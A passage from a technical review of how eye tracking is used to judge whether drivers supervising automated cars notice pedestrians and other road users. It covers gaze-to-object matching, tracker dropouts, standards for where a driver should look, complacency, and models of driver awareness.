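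The simplest matching rule is to have software draw a rectangle around each road user and count any gaze point inside it as a look at that road user. But the corners of a rectangle contain background, rectangles overlap in traffic, and a gaze point that just misses every rectangle counts as a look at nothing. Outlines that follow the shape of each object exclude the background in the corners. Outlining everything in the picture, including the road and the sky, also removes the gaps between objects, but a tiny error can then cause a look at a pedestrian to be counted as a look at the pavement.

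Recognising the object is a separate source of error. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* removed gaze error by placing 1,355 points by hand on objects in street photographs. A box detector named the object correctly 81% of the time overall, but only 57% for traffic lights. A program that outlined whatever lay under the point and then classified the cut-out was right only about 20% of the time, largely because it cut out parts, such as a tail light, instead of the whole car. A large model that takes both pictures and text did as well as the box detector overall and much better on traffic lights, but it needed about 14 seconds per picture, far too slow for a warning.

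To allow for gaze error, an analyst can add a safety margin around each object or choose the nearest candidate. Sharma and colleagues used a margin of 10 pixels to identify which objects drivers had looked at. A wider margin captures more real looks at the pedestrian but also more looks at the pavement beside her, and it may overlap with the parked car's margin. The nearest-candidate rule gives different results depending on whether the program measures distance to an object's centre or to its edge. In the laboratory test by Cao and colleagues, measuring to the centre gave 80% accuracy for road users, signs and signals and 69% for background. Measuring to the edge gave 68% and 83%, because a large background area next to a small object is nearly always close to the gaze point.

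Cao and colleagues therefore added a prior, meaning a weight that makes some answers more likely before the program considers where the driver is looking. A person has a weight of 1.5, a car 1.4, the road 1.0, a building 0.7 and the sky 0.5. The program computes the closeness of each candidate as exp(−d/τ), where d is the distance in pixels from the gaze point to the candidate's edge, or zero inside it, and τ sets how quickly closeness fades. It rescales the results to add up to 1, and then computes:

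score = closeness × weight^λ

The exponent λ ranges from 0.2, when one candidate is clearly closest, to 1, when all are equally close, so the prior has the most influence when the gaze is ambiguous.

Suppose the estimated gaze point is on the road, 10 pixels from the pedestrian's outline, and there are no other candidates. For road recordings, the researchers set τ to 34 pixels. The rescaled closeness is 0.57 for the road and 0.43 for the pedestrian. These values are nearly equal, so λ is close to 1. The pedestrian's score rises to about 0.64, and the program reports a look at the pedestrian. If the gaze point were 20 pixels from the outline, the program would report the road. The prior acts as a margin of about 13 pixels around a pedestrian who is next to road, and about 24 pixels around one in front of a building.

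### How well the 2026 systems work

For task-relevant objects, Cao and colleagues report 97.46% accuracy in the laboratory and 79.92% on real roads. Laboratory accuracy was 96.27% when background areas were included. The laboratory test was easy. Just after calibration, participants viewed a still street picture on a screen and stared at each object as the program highlighted it.

The road test used *Look Both Ways*, a public set of recordings of 28 drivers wearing eye-tracking glasses. For each recording, the researchers calibrated the system on 30% of the frames, spread evenly through the drive, and tested it on the rest. Most test frames came a fraction of a second before or after a calibration frame, with the driver in almost the same position. In ordinary driving, the system would have no eye-tracking glasses to calibrate against. The test also treated whatever object lay under the glasses'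 gaze point as the correct answer, so the system could get a perfect score by reproducing the glasses' errors.

Cars made up 96% of the task-relevant objects in this test, so the 79.92% mostly reflects performance on cars. The system was right for 81% of looks at cars, but for only 64% of looks at people and 47% of looks at traffic lights. Drivers looked at a person in just 101 frames.

Sharma and colleagues recorded 35 professional drivers, who each drove for about an hour in dense traffic in Kanpur, India, wearing eye-tracking glasses. Their program, TransGaze-Object, predicts which object the driver is looking at without first estimating a gaze point. It uses an image of the driver's face and the positions and sizes of boxes around nearby road users, signs and signals, and learns to pick one of the boxes or the background. On three drivers who were not in the training data, it was right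 in 59.45% of frames. The comparison method used *SGAP-Gaze* (Sharma and Chakraborty, 2026), an earlier program that estimates a gaze point, and checked which box contained that point. It was right in 50.98% of frames, but it was at a disadvantage because the correct answers were determined with a 10-pixel margin around each box, while its own check used no margin.

The improvement also depends on how often drivers look at objects. In the full recordings, the gaze was on a detected object in 38% of frames. The researchers left out many background frames to balance the data, and objects accounted for 67% of the test. Their error counts make it possible to work out the accuracy for each kind of frame and then for the original mix:

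| Frames | TransGaze-Object | Gaze point in a box |
|---|---|---|
| Driver looking at an object | 59% | 41% |
| Driver looking at background | 61% | 72% |
| Test mix, 67% objects | 59% | 51% |
| Original mix, 38% objects | 60% | 60% |

If the error rates stayed the same, the two methods would be equally accurate on an ordinary drive in Kanpur, and a program that always answered "background" would be more accurate than either, at 62%. TransGaze-Object is still much better at recognising looks at objects, which matters if the goal is to avoid warning drivers about hazards they have already looked at.

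The 80% and 60% were measured under different conditions, so they don't show that the system by Cao and colleagues is better. That system was calibrated for every recording, whereas TransGaze-Object was tested on new drivers without calibration. *Look Both Ways* averages about four traffic objects per picture, and many Kanpur pictures contain six to ten. Crowding probably explains a large part of the difference, because Sharma and Chakraborty's gaze-point program, trained separately on each dataset, had similar errors on both (6.0% of the picture's diagonal on *Look Both Ways* and 6.6% in Kanpur). The correct answers in Kanpur may also be less reliable, because they came from a model of glasses that works without calibration and for which Drews and Dierkes quote a mean error of about 5.5 degrees. An error of that size displaces the gaze point by nearly 5 m at a distance of 50 m, so some of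 the program's apparent mistakes may be measurement errors from the glasses.

### How a prior can hide a lapse

A prior that favours people and cars raises accuracy because drivers usually look at them. In the road test, adding the weights raised accuracy for task-relevant objects from 61% to 77%, and adjusting their influence according to the scene's ambiguity raised it to 80%. This improvement is useful for a system that highlights what the driver is probably looking at.

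A lapse detector, by contrast, must identify when a driver does not look where attentive drivers usually look. Suppose the driver is reading the billboard behind the pedestrian and never looks at her. If the estimated gaze point falls close to her outline, the prior may cause the system to count it as a look at her and withhold a needed warning. The same bias inflates her dwell share, the proportion of time the driver spends looking at her. It also makes drivers in general seem to prefer relevant objects, so a researcher who used such data as evidence of that preference would partly be measuring the weights.

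The road test can't show how often this happens, because Cao and colleagues left out frames in which the driver looked at pavements, buildings, vegetation or sky, the backgrounds that the prior penalises most. Accuracy on the road, which they did include, rose slightly, from 83% to 86%, perhaps because the road ranks above those other backgrounds. But the system misassigned about 6,900 road frames and correctly identified about 6,000 looks at task-relevant objects. If half of the misassigned frames went to task-relevant objects, more than a third of the system's reported looks at such objects would be false.

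A program without explicit weights can still be biased. TransGaze-Object has no such weights, but drivers were looking at objects in about three quarters of its training frames, twice the original share. When a driver was looking at background, the program labeled it as an object 39% of the time, compared with 28% for the gaze-point method. A lapse detector would be safer if it kept the ambiguity, for example by recording that the driver looked at either the pedestrian or the billboard. Researchers can also run their analysis with and without the prior to check whether their conclusions about attention change.

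### When the tracker loses the driver

Eye trackers sometimes produce no gaze estimate. In *MAESTRO* (2026), recordings of people listening to speech while wearing eye-tracking glasses, 80% of gaze samples were valid on average, but two participants had only 27% and 42%. Blinks, objects blocking the cameras and looks beyond the cameras' range caused most of the losses. In *Effectiveness of a time to fixate for fitness to drive evaluation*, a driving assessment of neurological patients that used eye-tracking glasses, researchers could calculate their main measure for only 56 of 91 people.

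In cars, gaps in eye tracking tend to come at important moments. Shabani and Farhani (2026), in *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human–Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts*, recorded ten drivers for 10.5 hours with a tracker on the windscreen and glasses as a reference. The windscreen tracker lost the driver's head 8.5% of the time, in 2,047 separate events, mostly during large head turns when drivers were checking mirrors, looking over their shoulders or scanning junctions.

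Gaps in the tracking data bias the result whether an analyst ignores them or counts them as looks away from the road. Suppose that in one minute a driver looks at the road ahead for 45 seconds and elsewhere for 9, and the tracker loses his eyes for 6 seconds while he checks over his shoulder. His road-centre share is 83% if the analyst drops the gap and 75% if the analyst counts it as time off the road. The first figure omits the shoulder checks, which are careful driving, and the second treats them as inattention. The tracker would record the same gap if he had spent those 6 seconds turning round to find a bag on the back seat, so the gap alone doesn't show whether he was attending to the road.

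Shabani and Farhani tried to fill the gaps as they happened, using the driver's gaze and head movements over the previous two seconds together with video of the scene. Their forecasts were off by 10.5 degrees when the video continued during the gap and by 12.9 degrees when it froze at the last frame before it. Assuming that the driver was still looking at the last recorded point gave an error of 22 degrees. The 10.5-degree figure is optimistic because the video came from the glasses, so it showed which way the head had turned. Even that error amounts to about 9 m at a distance of 50 m. Such a forecast might indicate which side of the car a driver is checking, but it can't establish whether the driver looked at a particular pedestrian.

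For researchers, the better remedy for a gap in the fixation data is to review the video, as reviewers in a 2026 hazard study at Leeds did for events without recorded fixations. A warning system must respond too quickly for that. It should treat a gap as missing information rather than as evidence that the driver failed to look. If the camera still captures the driver's head, the system can use the head's direction to distinguish a shoulder check from a look down at a phone.

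## Deciding which objects were relevant, and when

Even if the tracker worked perfectly and showed that the driver in the running example looked at the pedestrian for 0.3 seconds and at the billboard for 2 seconds, we couldn't judge his supervision without a standard for where he should have looked. Researchers set that standard in four main ways: they ask an expert which objects mattered, write rules about required checks, use the gaze of people who supervised well, or calculate how often an ideal observer would look. The same recording can pass by one standard and fail by another.

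### Asking an expert

A relevant object is one whose state the supervisor needs to know at that moment to supervise safely. The most direct way to identify such objects is to have someone pick them out from the recording. Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020), in *Measuring Driver Perception*, did this for 13 drivers who made 91 left turns at busy junctions in Delft, driving manually. After the drives, the paper's second author judged whether a driver would have wanted to monitor each road user at any time during the turn, based mainly on who had priority. A car waiting to cross the main road was relevant, but a cyclist on the path to the right of the junction was not.

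In the study's best-known result, drivers fixated near 72.8% of relevant road users and 27.8% of irrelevant ones. A road user counted if the driver's gaze came within 2 degrees of its centre at least once while the car was tracking it, however briefly, so the percentages don't measure how long drivers looked. The researchers used only the horizontal angle because the car's pitching disturbed the vertical one. A look at a sign above another car could therefore count as a look at that car.

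Drivers' gaze in Delft came within 2 degrees of 63% of the cars but only 22% of the pedestrians. Cao and colleagues cite these percentages in support of giving some classes of object more weight than others, but relevance in Delft depended on where a road user was and where it was going. The judge classed 168 of the 409 cars and 63 of the 77 pedestrians as irrelevant. The system by Cao and colleagues also weights people above cars, which the percentages do not support.

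Stapel and colleagues also tested what the drivers had noticed by asking them, about a minute after each turn, to pick out pictures of the road users they had met from a set that included decoys. Drivers recognised 36.1% of the relevant road users and 19.4% of the irrelevant ones, and wrongly chose 6.7% of the decoys. A statistical model that used only gaze could tell relevant from irrelevant road users 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It predicted recognition correctly 72.8% of the time, barely better than the 70.7% achieved by always answering "not recognised". Gaze helped so little because, according to the published counts, drivers recognised 40% of the relevant road users they had fixated near and 34% of those they had not. Drivers must have forgotten some of the road users they had noticed, since they found the test very hard and had driven safely past many that they failed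 to recognise.

Expert judgement takes account of context that a simple rule would miss, but only one expert assigned the labels, and another might have disagreed. The labels also covered the whole turn, so an oncoming car that mattered for two seconds would still count as relevant if the driver first looked at it after it had passed.

### Writing rules

A rule states the required check in advance, so nobody has to judge each recording. Rules can specify timing too. Temporal logic, which computer scientists developed to verify programs, has symbols for ideas such as "always" and "at the next step". If an analyst cuts a recording into one-second steps, a rule for the pedestrian might be:

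always (pedestrian at kerb → look at her now, at the next step, or at the one after)

A driver who looks at the road, then at his phone, then at the pedestrian has satisfied the rule so far. But "always" means the test applies again at every step, so he has to keep looking back at her within three seconds for as long as she stands there. An analyst who wants to require only one look can change the condition to "pedestrian first appears at kerb". Writing the rule formally exposes such ambiguities and lets a program report exactly at which step the driver broke the rule.

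A program can also learn such formulas from data. In *Visual Attention-based Pilots' Status Monitoring*, Lyu (2025) turned recordings from a flight simulator into sequences of visits to instruments, each with a duration level. A neural network then learned formulas that separated pilots who were out of the loop from the others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was about 0.8 out of 1. People can read the formulas, which is an advantage over most learned classifiers. However, a learned formula describes how two groups of recordings differ. It may reflect a harmless habit of one group, and it doesn't establish where a pilot ought to look.

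A more serious weakness of rules in an automated car is that they may fail at the same time as the automation if they rely on the car's own sensors and software. A program can apply the pedestrian rule only if it has data showing that a pedestrian is there. In the Tempe crash, the software never classified the victim as a pedestrian, so the rule would not have applied to her.

### Using the gaze of good supervisors

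A third approach is to record people who do the job well and treat gaze that differs from theirs as suspect. It is hard to tell who did the job well, though, because failures are so rare that most poor supervisors finish a drive without incident. The Tempe operator, for example, once looked down for 26.5 seconds without incident.

Some researchers instead use gaze during manual driving as the model. In *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021) alternated control between the driver and the car on a simulated track. In some automated stretches, the car replayed the driver's own earlier steering, so the view was the same with and without control. Drivers typically looked 2.0 seconds ahead when steering and 2.17 seconds ahead during the replay, and their eyes tracked points along the road in a similar way. Mole and colleagues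 suggest that gaze that differs greatly from gaze in manual driving could therefore indicate that a driver isn't monitoring closely.

The track consisted of grass and white lines, with no traffic, and participants kept their hands on the wheel. On a real street, a driver who no longer has to steer can spend more time watching the pedestrian, which would be an improvement on where people look when driving manually. Mole and colleagues cite another study in which the share of looks directed far ahead in bends rose from 4.5% to 32.3% under automation. A monitoring system that treated manual drivers' gaze as correct might count these drivers as inattentive when they were anticipating the road. Stapel and colleagues object more broadly that where people usually look may be a poor guide to where they should look when something unexpected happens.

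### Senders's model of ideal sampling

Calculating the ideal avoids relying on anyone's habits. John Senders, a pioneer of research on how people monitor instruments, did this for a bank of dials with unpredictably moving pointers. The observer had to press a button whenever a pointer passed a limit. Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders’s Models of Visual Sampling Behavior*, explain how he adapted a theorem from communications engineering. If the fastest component of a signal has a frequency of W cycles per second (its bandwidth, in hertz), an observer who reads it at 2W times per second or slightly faster loses no information. This gives two formulas:

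looks per second = 2W

share of time needed = 2W × D

where D is the duration of a look in seconds. A dial with a bandwidth of 0.2 Hz needs 0.4 looks per second, or one every 2.5 seconds. If each look lasts 0.3 seconds, the dial takes up 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12%, of the observer's time. Adding up the shares for all the dials shows whether one person can monitor them. If the total exceeds 100%, even an ideal observer will fall behind.

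A modern repetition of the experiment had 86 participants and six dials. The fitted line for how often people looked at a dial was 0.64W + 0.20 looks per second, very close to the line from Senders's own six-dial data:

| Bandwidth of dial | Ideal looks per second | Actual looks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 Hz | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.48 Hz | 0.96 | 0.51 |

People looked more often at faster dials, as the model predicts, but they checked the slowest dial far too often and the fastest about half as often as they should have. They could not have followed the ideal schedule, because their glances lasted about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds and checking all six dials would have taken about 125% of their time. In an easier task with four dials, Senders's participants checked the dials at a rate of 2.44W, slightly above the ideal.

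An observer who looks at fixed intervals also ignores what they have just seen. Senders compared the task to reading beside a swimming pool while a baby crawls nearby. A sensible reader looks up sooner if the baby was close to the edge, heading for it, or generally active. His conditional model similarly calculates the probability that a pointer is past its limit at each moment after a reading. Suppose the 0.2 Hz pointer averages 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 100, and the limit is 100. The probability peaks at 16% 2.5 seconds after a reading of 0, but at about 24% only 1.1 seconds after a reading of 70. An observer who looks again at the peak should therefore return more than twice as soon after the reading of 70. Participants in the repeated experiment did look more at pointers that were near the limit or moving fast.

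This idea applies to driving better than the numbers do. A driver should look back sooner at a pedestrian who was leaning towards the road than at one who was facing a shop window. But a pedestrian who stands still for ten seconds and then steps out has no known bandwidth, so an analyst can't calculate how often the driver needs to look at them.

### Looking at the right dial at the right time

De Winter and colleagues used the same 86-person experiment to test whether a standard of this kind predicts performance. Participants watched seven 90-second videos of the six dials and pressed the space bar when any pointer crossed its threshold. Each person's sampling score was the percentage of crossings for which they fixated on the correct dial within half a second before or after the crossing. Their performance score was the percentage for which they pressed the space bar in the same window.

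| | Looked at the dial | Did not look |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the space bar | 20,839 (61%) | 5,208 (28%) |
| Did not press | 13,445 (39%) | 13,135 (72%) |

The correlation between looking and pressing was 0.31 across individual crossings, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.78 across people. The difference is mainly due to averaging. Whether someone responds to one crossing depends on many things besides gaze, such as a late press or a moment's confusion about the pointer, but most of this chance variation cancels out over the roughly 600 crossings each person faced. If the percentages in the table applied to everyone, a person who looked at 80% of crossings would respond to about 54% of all crossings, and one who looked at 50% would respond to about 45%. Chance would typically shift each figure by only 2 points, so the difference would be easy to see in the totals but very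 hard to detect in any single crossing.

The correlation across people may also reflect traits such as diligence, which would make someone both look and respond more. It therefore supports using gaze to rank supervisors after a long session, but a warning system has to judge individual moments, for which 0.31 is the relevant figure. A system that treated every crossing without a look as a miss would have caught only 49% of the misses, because the person was looking at the dial during the rest. It would also have raised a false alarm for 20% of the crossings that people responded to. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that these error rates may be too high for real-time feedback.

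Some responses made without looking at the dial were probably accidental. A crossing occurred about once a second and participants pressed the same key for all six dials, so a press meant for one dial could easily fall within the response window for another.

The researchers also compared gaze with a freeze probe. After each video, the screen went blank and participants drew where each pointer had been. They put it on the correct side of the threshold 57.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and this score had a correlation of only 0.20 with performance. However, the comparison gave gaze an advantage, because the sampling score used hundreds of crossings and the same one-second windows as the performance score, while the freeze score used 42 answers about the ends of the videos. Participants also had little reason to remember the positions of pointers that moved randomly. Gaze was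 the better predictor in this task, but a freeze probe could do better in one where supervisors need to remember what they saw.

### SEEV: salience, effort, expectancy and value

Dials on a panel differ mainly in how fast they move, but objects on a street also differ in how much they matter. Christopher Wickens and colleagues added this to Senders's approach in the SEEV model, which predicts how attention divides among areas from four properties:

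- **Salience (S)** is how much the area stands out.
- **Effort (EF)** is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it.
- **Expectancy (EX)** is how often new information appears there, which corresponds to Senders's bandwidth.
- **Value (V)** is how important the information is to the task.

A common form of the model is:

attention score = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The small letters are weights that the analyst chooses or fits to data. Dividing each area's score by the total gives its predicted share of attention.

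Here is an invented example with ratings from 0 to 3 and all the weights set to 1. The billboard is bright and changes its picture now and then:

| | S | EF | EX | V | Score | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 50% |
| Parked car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| Billboard | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 30% |

This predicts what a typical driver will do, including being drawn to a bright billboard. Using it as a standard for what drivers should do would mean accepting that distraction. To set a standard, an analyst can leave out salience and effort, since neither makes an object more important. The billboard's share then falls to 12.5%, which is still too high for an object with no value. Multiplying expectancy by value, so that new information counts only if it matters, gives the pedestrian 86%, the parked car 14% and the billboard nothing.

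The SEEV model has mostly been used to predict where people will look. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe its use in NASA software that simulates the gaze of people operating complex systems. Most early applications to driving treated everything outside the car as one area, so they could not distinguish a pedestrian from a billboard. Cassavaugh, Bos and colleagues, in *Assessment of the SEEV Model to Predict Attention Allocation at Intersections*, instead modelled attention to individual vehicles, signs and traffic controls. But a close match between predicted and actual gaze shows only that the model describes what people do. An expert still has to assign a value to each object, such as 3 for a pedestrian and 1 for a parked car, and those values should change if the car's door starts to open. SEEV makes these judgements explicit and easy to criticise.

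### How instructions and events move the eyes

The value of an object depends on what the supervisor is there to do. Eisma, Eijssen and de Winter (2022), in *What Attracts the Driver’s Eye?*, showed 20 students videos of a motorway drive and asked them to monitor the car as if it were driving itself. In some trials they also had to press a key whenever the speed crossed 100 km/h. In others, they had to hold a key down while another vehicle was alongside. Everyone saw the same three videos under each instruction. Averaged over the videos, their gaze divided as follows:

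| Instruction | Windscreen | Left mirror | Right mirror | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 67% | 13% | 7% | 14% |
| Also watch the speed | 46% | 9% | 4% | 41% |
| Also watch for vehicles alongside | 67% | 16% | 7% | 10% |

A driver monitoring system that required 67% of gaze to be on the windscreen would have flagged the students who were watching the speed as instructed. Instructions for real supervisors should be based on what the automation does badly. If a car holds its speed reliably but sometimes fails to detect pedestrians, its supervisor should look at the speedometer only occasionally.

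Where students looked depended as much on events as on instructions. They looked more at the left mirror as an overtaking vehicle grew larger in it, and just before the car moved to the left lane. They looked at the speedometer when the road was quiet or, if they had been told to watch it, when the speed was close to 100 km/h. The students rested their heads in a support and watched a screen only 30 degrees wide, so the percentages would differ in a real car. The researchers suggest that a monitoring system could check whether a driver looks in the relevant mirror while another car is passing, rather than require a fixed amount of mirror use.

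Averages over a whole drive leave out this timing. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, point out that dwell share, the most common summary of pilots' gaze, doesn't record when the pilot looked. They describe two measures that do: whether the pilot fixated on an indicator after it changed, and the time between looks at the same area, which they call neglect latency.

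Suppose two drivers each spend 6 seconds of one minute looking at the left mirror, and an overtaking car is visible there from second 30 to second 36. The first driver looks for one second at a time, starting at seconds 5, 15, 25, 31, 45 and 55. The second looks only during the first 6 seconds.

| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell share | 10% | 10% |
| Delay before looking at the overtaking car | 1 second | Never looked |
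| Longest time without a look | 13 seconds | 54 seconds |

An event-timed measure depends on a good choice of event and time window, and it can't show that the supervisor understood what he saw. Mumaw and Billman describe a simulator study in which a Boeing 747's automation was in a mode that would prevent the plane from descending when planned. Four of 20 pilots made sure that the correct mode was on. Of the other 16, nine fixated on the wrong mode in time but did nothing about it, so a rule that required only a look would have passed them.

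### Is looking less at reliable automation a lapse?

People check reliable automation less often, which some researchers call complacency. Others argue that attention is limited, so a sensible supervisor directs it where it is most likely to be useful, and a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. A supervisor who takes one 0.3-second look every 2.5 seconds will miss 48% of one-second warnings that come at random times, even if that schedule is the best available. To show complacency, a researcher would have to show that the person looked less often than an ideal supervisor with the same workload.

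A simple calculation shows how far an ideal supervisor would relax. Suppose that each look costs c in lost time for other tasks, that failures occur at a rate of λ per second, and that each second of delay in noticing one does harm h. With a look every t seconds, a failure goes unnoticed for t/2 on average, so the cost per second is:

c/t + λ·h·t/2

This is lowest when t = √(2c/(λ·h)). If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between looks becomes 10 times longer, so a supervisor who used to look every 5 seconds should now look every 50 seconds. Looking less often is rational here, although looking every 500 seconds would be too infrequent.

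The calculation assumes that harm builds up gradually, as it might when a drone drifts off its route. But in the pedestrian example, the driver faces a deadline. If the pedestrian steps out 50 m ahead, he can't safely look away for more than 1.1 seconds, however reliable the car is. Better automation makes it less likely that a long look away will end in a crash, but it doesn't give him more time when the automation fails.

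Two further problems weaken the case that a driver who looks less is being rational. He benefits from reading his phone while the pedestrian bears most of the risk, so the amount of looking that suits him may not suit everyone. He also has too little experience to know how reliable the car is. If it has handled 300 pedestrians without an error, he can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 100 times, and a failure rate close to that would be terrible.

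Whether a missed observation counts as a lapse depends more on the person's task than on their motive. A Level 2 driver has agreed to watch the road constantly, so failing to notice a pedestrian is a lapse even if the driver's timing of looks made sense to him. For a drone pilot whose job is to check several aircraft in turn, waiting longer between looks at a reliable one may be good supervision. Telling drivers to try harder may achieve little, because they see almost no benefit from constant checks and so have a reason to stop making them.

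### Gaze as a measure of trust

If people look less at automation they trust, researchers might be able to use gaze to measure trust without a questionnaire. They could also track changes during a drive, but trust is only one of the things that affect where people look. In the motorway experiment, a change of instruction nearly tripled the time students spent looking at the dashboard, although nothing about the car had changed to make them trust it less.

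The design of the display has a similar effect. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a study of partially automated driving, compared two interfaces just before the automation suspended itself. Before bends, drivers spent 10% of their fixation time on the instrument cluster with the first interface and 2% with the second. Where the lane markings had worn away, they spent 13% and 5%. The researchers concluded that the first interface had held drivers' attention for longer. If fixation time is read as a measure of trust, the same figures could mean that those drivers were more suspicious of the automation.

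Drivers may rarely look at the road because they trust the car, or because they are tired or absorbed in a message, even if they trust it very little. Staring at the road can be a sign of distrust or of daydreaming. Researchers can infer trust from gaze more reliably when they keep the route, instructions and display the same, vary only the automation's reliability, and ask people separately how much they trust it. Even then, a drop in checking doesn't show that supervisors have come to trust the automation too much, because that depends on how often it fails and how much time they have to respond.

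## Estimating which road users a supervising driver has noticed

Even when a system knows that the pedestrian matters, it still has to estimate whether the driver knows she is there. Some drivers turn collision warnings off, and Zhu, Misu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism*, blame this largely on warnings about dangers that the driver has already seen. They and several other groups have tried to build systems that warn only about what the driver has missed. Such a system works roughly as follows:

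1. Sensors track each vehicle and pedestrian near the car.
2. Software matches the driver's gaze over the past several seconds to these road users, with the errors described earlier.
3. For each road user, the software calculates a set of numbers, such as how long the driver looked at it.
4. A rule or a learned model turns the numbers into an estimate of whether the driver is aware of that road user.

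A learned model needs training examples in which researchers have measured people's awareness in some other way, such as with freeze probes.

### What goes into the estimate

The simplest input is whether the driver fixated on the road user. Zhu and colleagues counted a fixation when the gaze stayed within 2.5 degrees of an object for more than 120 milliseconds, which is long enough to recognise something in the centre of vision. Gaze that sweeps across an object during a saccade, a rapid eye movement between fixations, should not count. In *Modeling Drivers’ Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gupta and colleagues found that their model's accuracy fell from 72% to 67% when they left saccades in the data.

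A second input is the total time the driver's gaze spent on or near the object. A longer look gives the driver more chance to see which way the pedestrian is facing. But it doesn't always mean the driver knows more, because the pedestrian may be hard to make out or the driver may be thinking about something else.

The time since the last look matters because people forget and road users move. Someone who was facing a shop window five seconds ago may now be turning towards the road. Biswas and colleagues varied the length of gaze history their model received. It was 65% accurate with 5 seconds, 72% with 10 seconds and 69% with 20 seconds. Marking recent gaze points more strongly than old ones raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, so the order of looks within the 10 seconds seems to matter less than where they fell.

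The model can partly account for peripheral vision by using each object's distance from the gaze point. Zhu and colleagues drew four circles around the gaze point, with radii of 2.5, 4.1, 9.1 and 15 degrees. For each circle, they calculated how long the object had spent inside it, how long ago it was last inside, and its average distance from the gaze point while inside. This graded measure is more realistic than a single cut-off. In *Beyond the tracked line of sight*, Bickerdt, Wendland and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual limits of peripheral vision don't carry over to natural viewing of a wide scene, because they come from laboratory tests with isolated objects and a fixed gaze. In the left-turn study in Delft, Stapel and colleagues were surprised that drivers later recognised 18% of the road users that had never come within 10 degrees of their gaze. Guessing doesn't fully explain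 this, since the drivers rarely chose decoys.

An object's size and motion affect how easily a driver can notice it without looking straight at it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos explain that a car appears as a large block of moving colour, whereas a motorcycle at the same distance is small and blends into the clutter of signposts and trees. Zhu and colleagues also included the object's contrast with its background and whether its path crossed that of the driver's car. Another of their inputs records whether the object crossed the border of an answer area in the last second before the freeze. This helps to predict wrong answers on the test, but it is of doubtful value for a warning system because a driver who answers wrongly may have been well aware of the object.

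Finally, a model can include memory. One simple method reduces awareness by a fixed fraction, ε, for each second without a look:

awareness after t seconds = starting awareness × (1 − ε)^t

If ε is 0.1, awareness falls to 59% of its starting value after 5 seconds and to 35% after 10. Zhu and colleagues instead modelled the limited capacity of short-term memory. Their program ranked the objects in a scene by how likely the driver was to be aware of them and calculated tanh(rank − 7) for each. This value is close to −1 for the first few objects, 0 for the seventh and close to +1 from the ninth onwards, so a second model could learn to lower its estimates for objects far down the list. The scenes contained 7.5 objects on average, so the limit can have made little difference in many of them.

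Neither method accounts for what the driver does between the look and when the information is needed. *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* describes simulator experiments in which drivers pulling out at a junction failed to report 13% to 18% of approaching motorcycles. Their eye movements were much the same for reported and unreported motorcycles, but when they failed to report one, they had made more head movements and waited longer between first fixating on it and pulling out. They may have noticed the motorcycle and then forgotten it while checking elsewhere. A model that used only the quality of the original look would not detect such forgetting.

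### A rule and a model that disagree

The simple rule is that a driver has noticed everything he has fixated on in the last 10 seconds and nothing else. Suppose the driver in the running example fixated on the pedestrian for 0.2 seconds when she was still more than 100 m away. He has been looking into a side street on the left for the 4 seconds since then. A van is now pulling out of that street, 5 degrees from his gaze point, and he has not fixated on it.

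An invented model gives each road user a score:

score = −1 + 2F − 0.3T + 1.5L + M

F is the number of seconds of fixation in the last 10 seconds. T is the number of seconds since the object was last within 9 degrees of the gaze point. L is 1 if the object is large and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if it is moving and 0 otherwise. The probability that the driver is aware of the object is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

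| | Pedestrian | Van |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation in the last 10 seconds (F) | 0.2 s | 0 s |
| Time since within 9 degrees of gaze (T) | 4 s | 0 s |
| Large (L) | 0 | 1 |
| Moving (M) | 0 | 1 |
| Score | −1.8 | 1.5 |
| Simple rule | Noticed | Not noticed |
| Model's probability of awareness | 14% | 82% |

A system that used the rule would warn the driver about the van but not the pedestrian, while one that used the model would do the opposite. The model's estimate looks more sensible here, but it could be wrong about both. The driver may remember the pedestrian, or he may be daydreaming and not know that a van is moving in front of him, and the inputs would be the same in either case.

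### Do learned models beat the rule?

Zhu and colleagues tested 44 people who watched driving videos on a large screen while turning a steering wheel and pressing pedals to follow the video. The video paused eight times. At each pause, participants saw the same street without its vehicles and pedestrians, and had to match the missing road users to numbered positions. They gave 1,232 answers about 28 objects. Participants were unaware of the object in 55.8% of cases, so always predicting "unaware" would be right 55.8% of the time. The fixation rule was right in 54.9% of cases, and the full model in 72.4%.

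These figures understate how well closeness of gaze predicts what a person noticed, because the rule's 2.5-degree limit was in the wrong place. When the researchers varied the limit, the rule's AUC was 0.713, compared with 0.762 for the full model. The AUC is the probability that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen object that the person noticed than to one that the person missed, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

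The evidence that the memory adjustment helps is weak. The adjustment raised accuracy from 71.5% to 72.4%, or about 11 more correct answers, while the AUC fell slightly from 0.768 to 0.762. Of the several memory capacities tested, seven worked best. Seven is also a well-known estimate of short-term memory capacity, but with a gain this small, the match could easily be luck.

Biswas and colleagues wanted to know when drivers became aware of each object, which occasional freezes can't show. They had 20 people wear a headset with an eye tracker and drive through a virtual town. Each time the drivers noticed a new vehicle, pedestrian or two-wheeler, they pressed a button to indicate its direction. The researchers labelled each object "unaware" before the press and "aware" after it. They trained a neural network on pictures that combined the outlines of the road users with the driver's gaze points,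 and tested it on people who were not in the training data.

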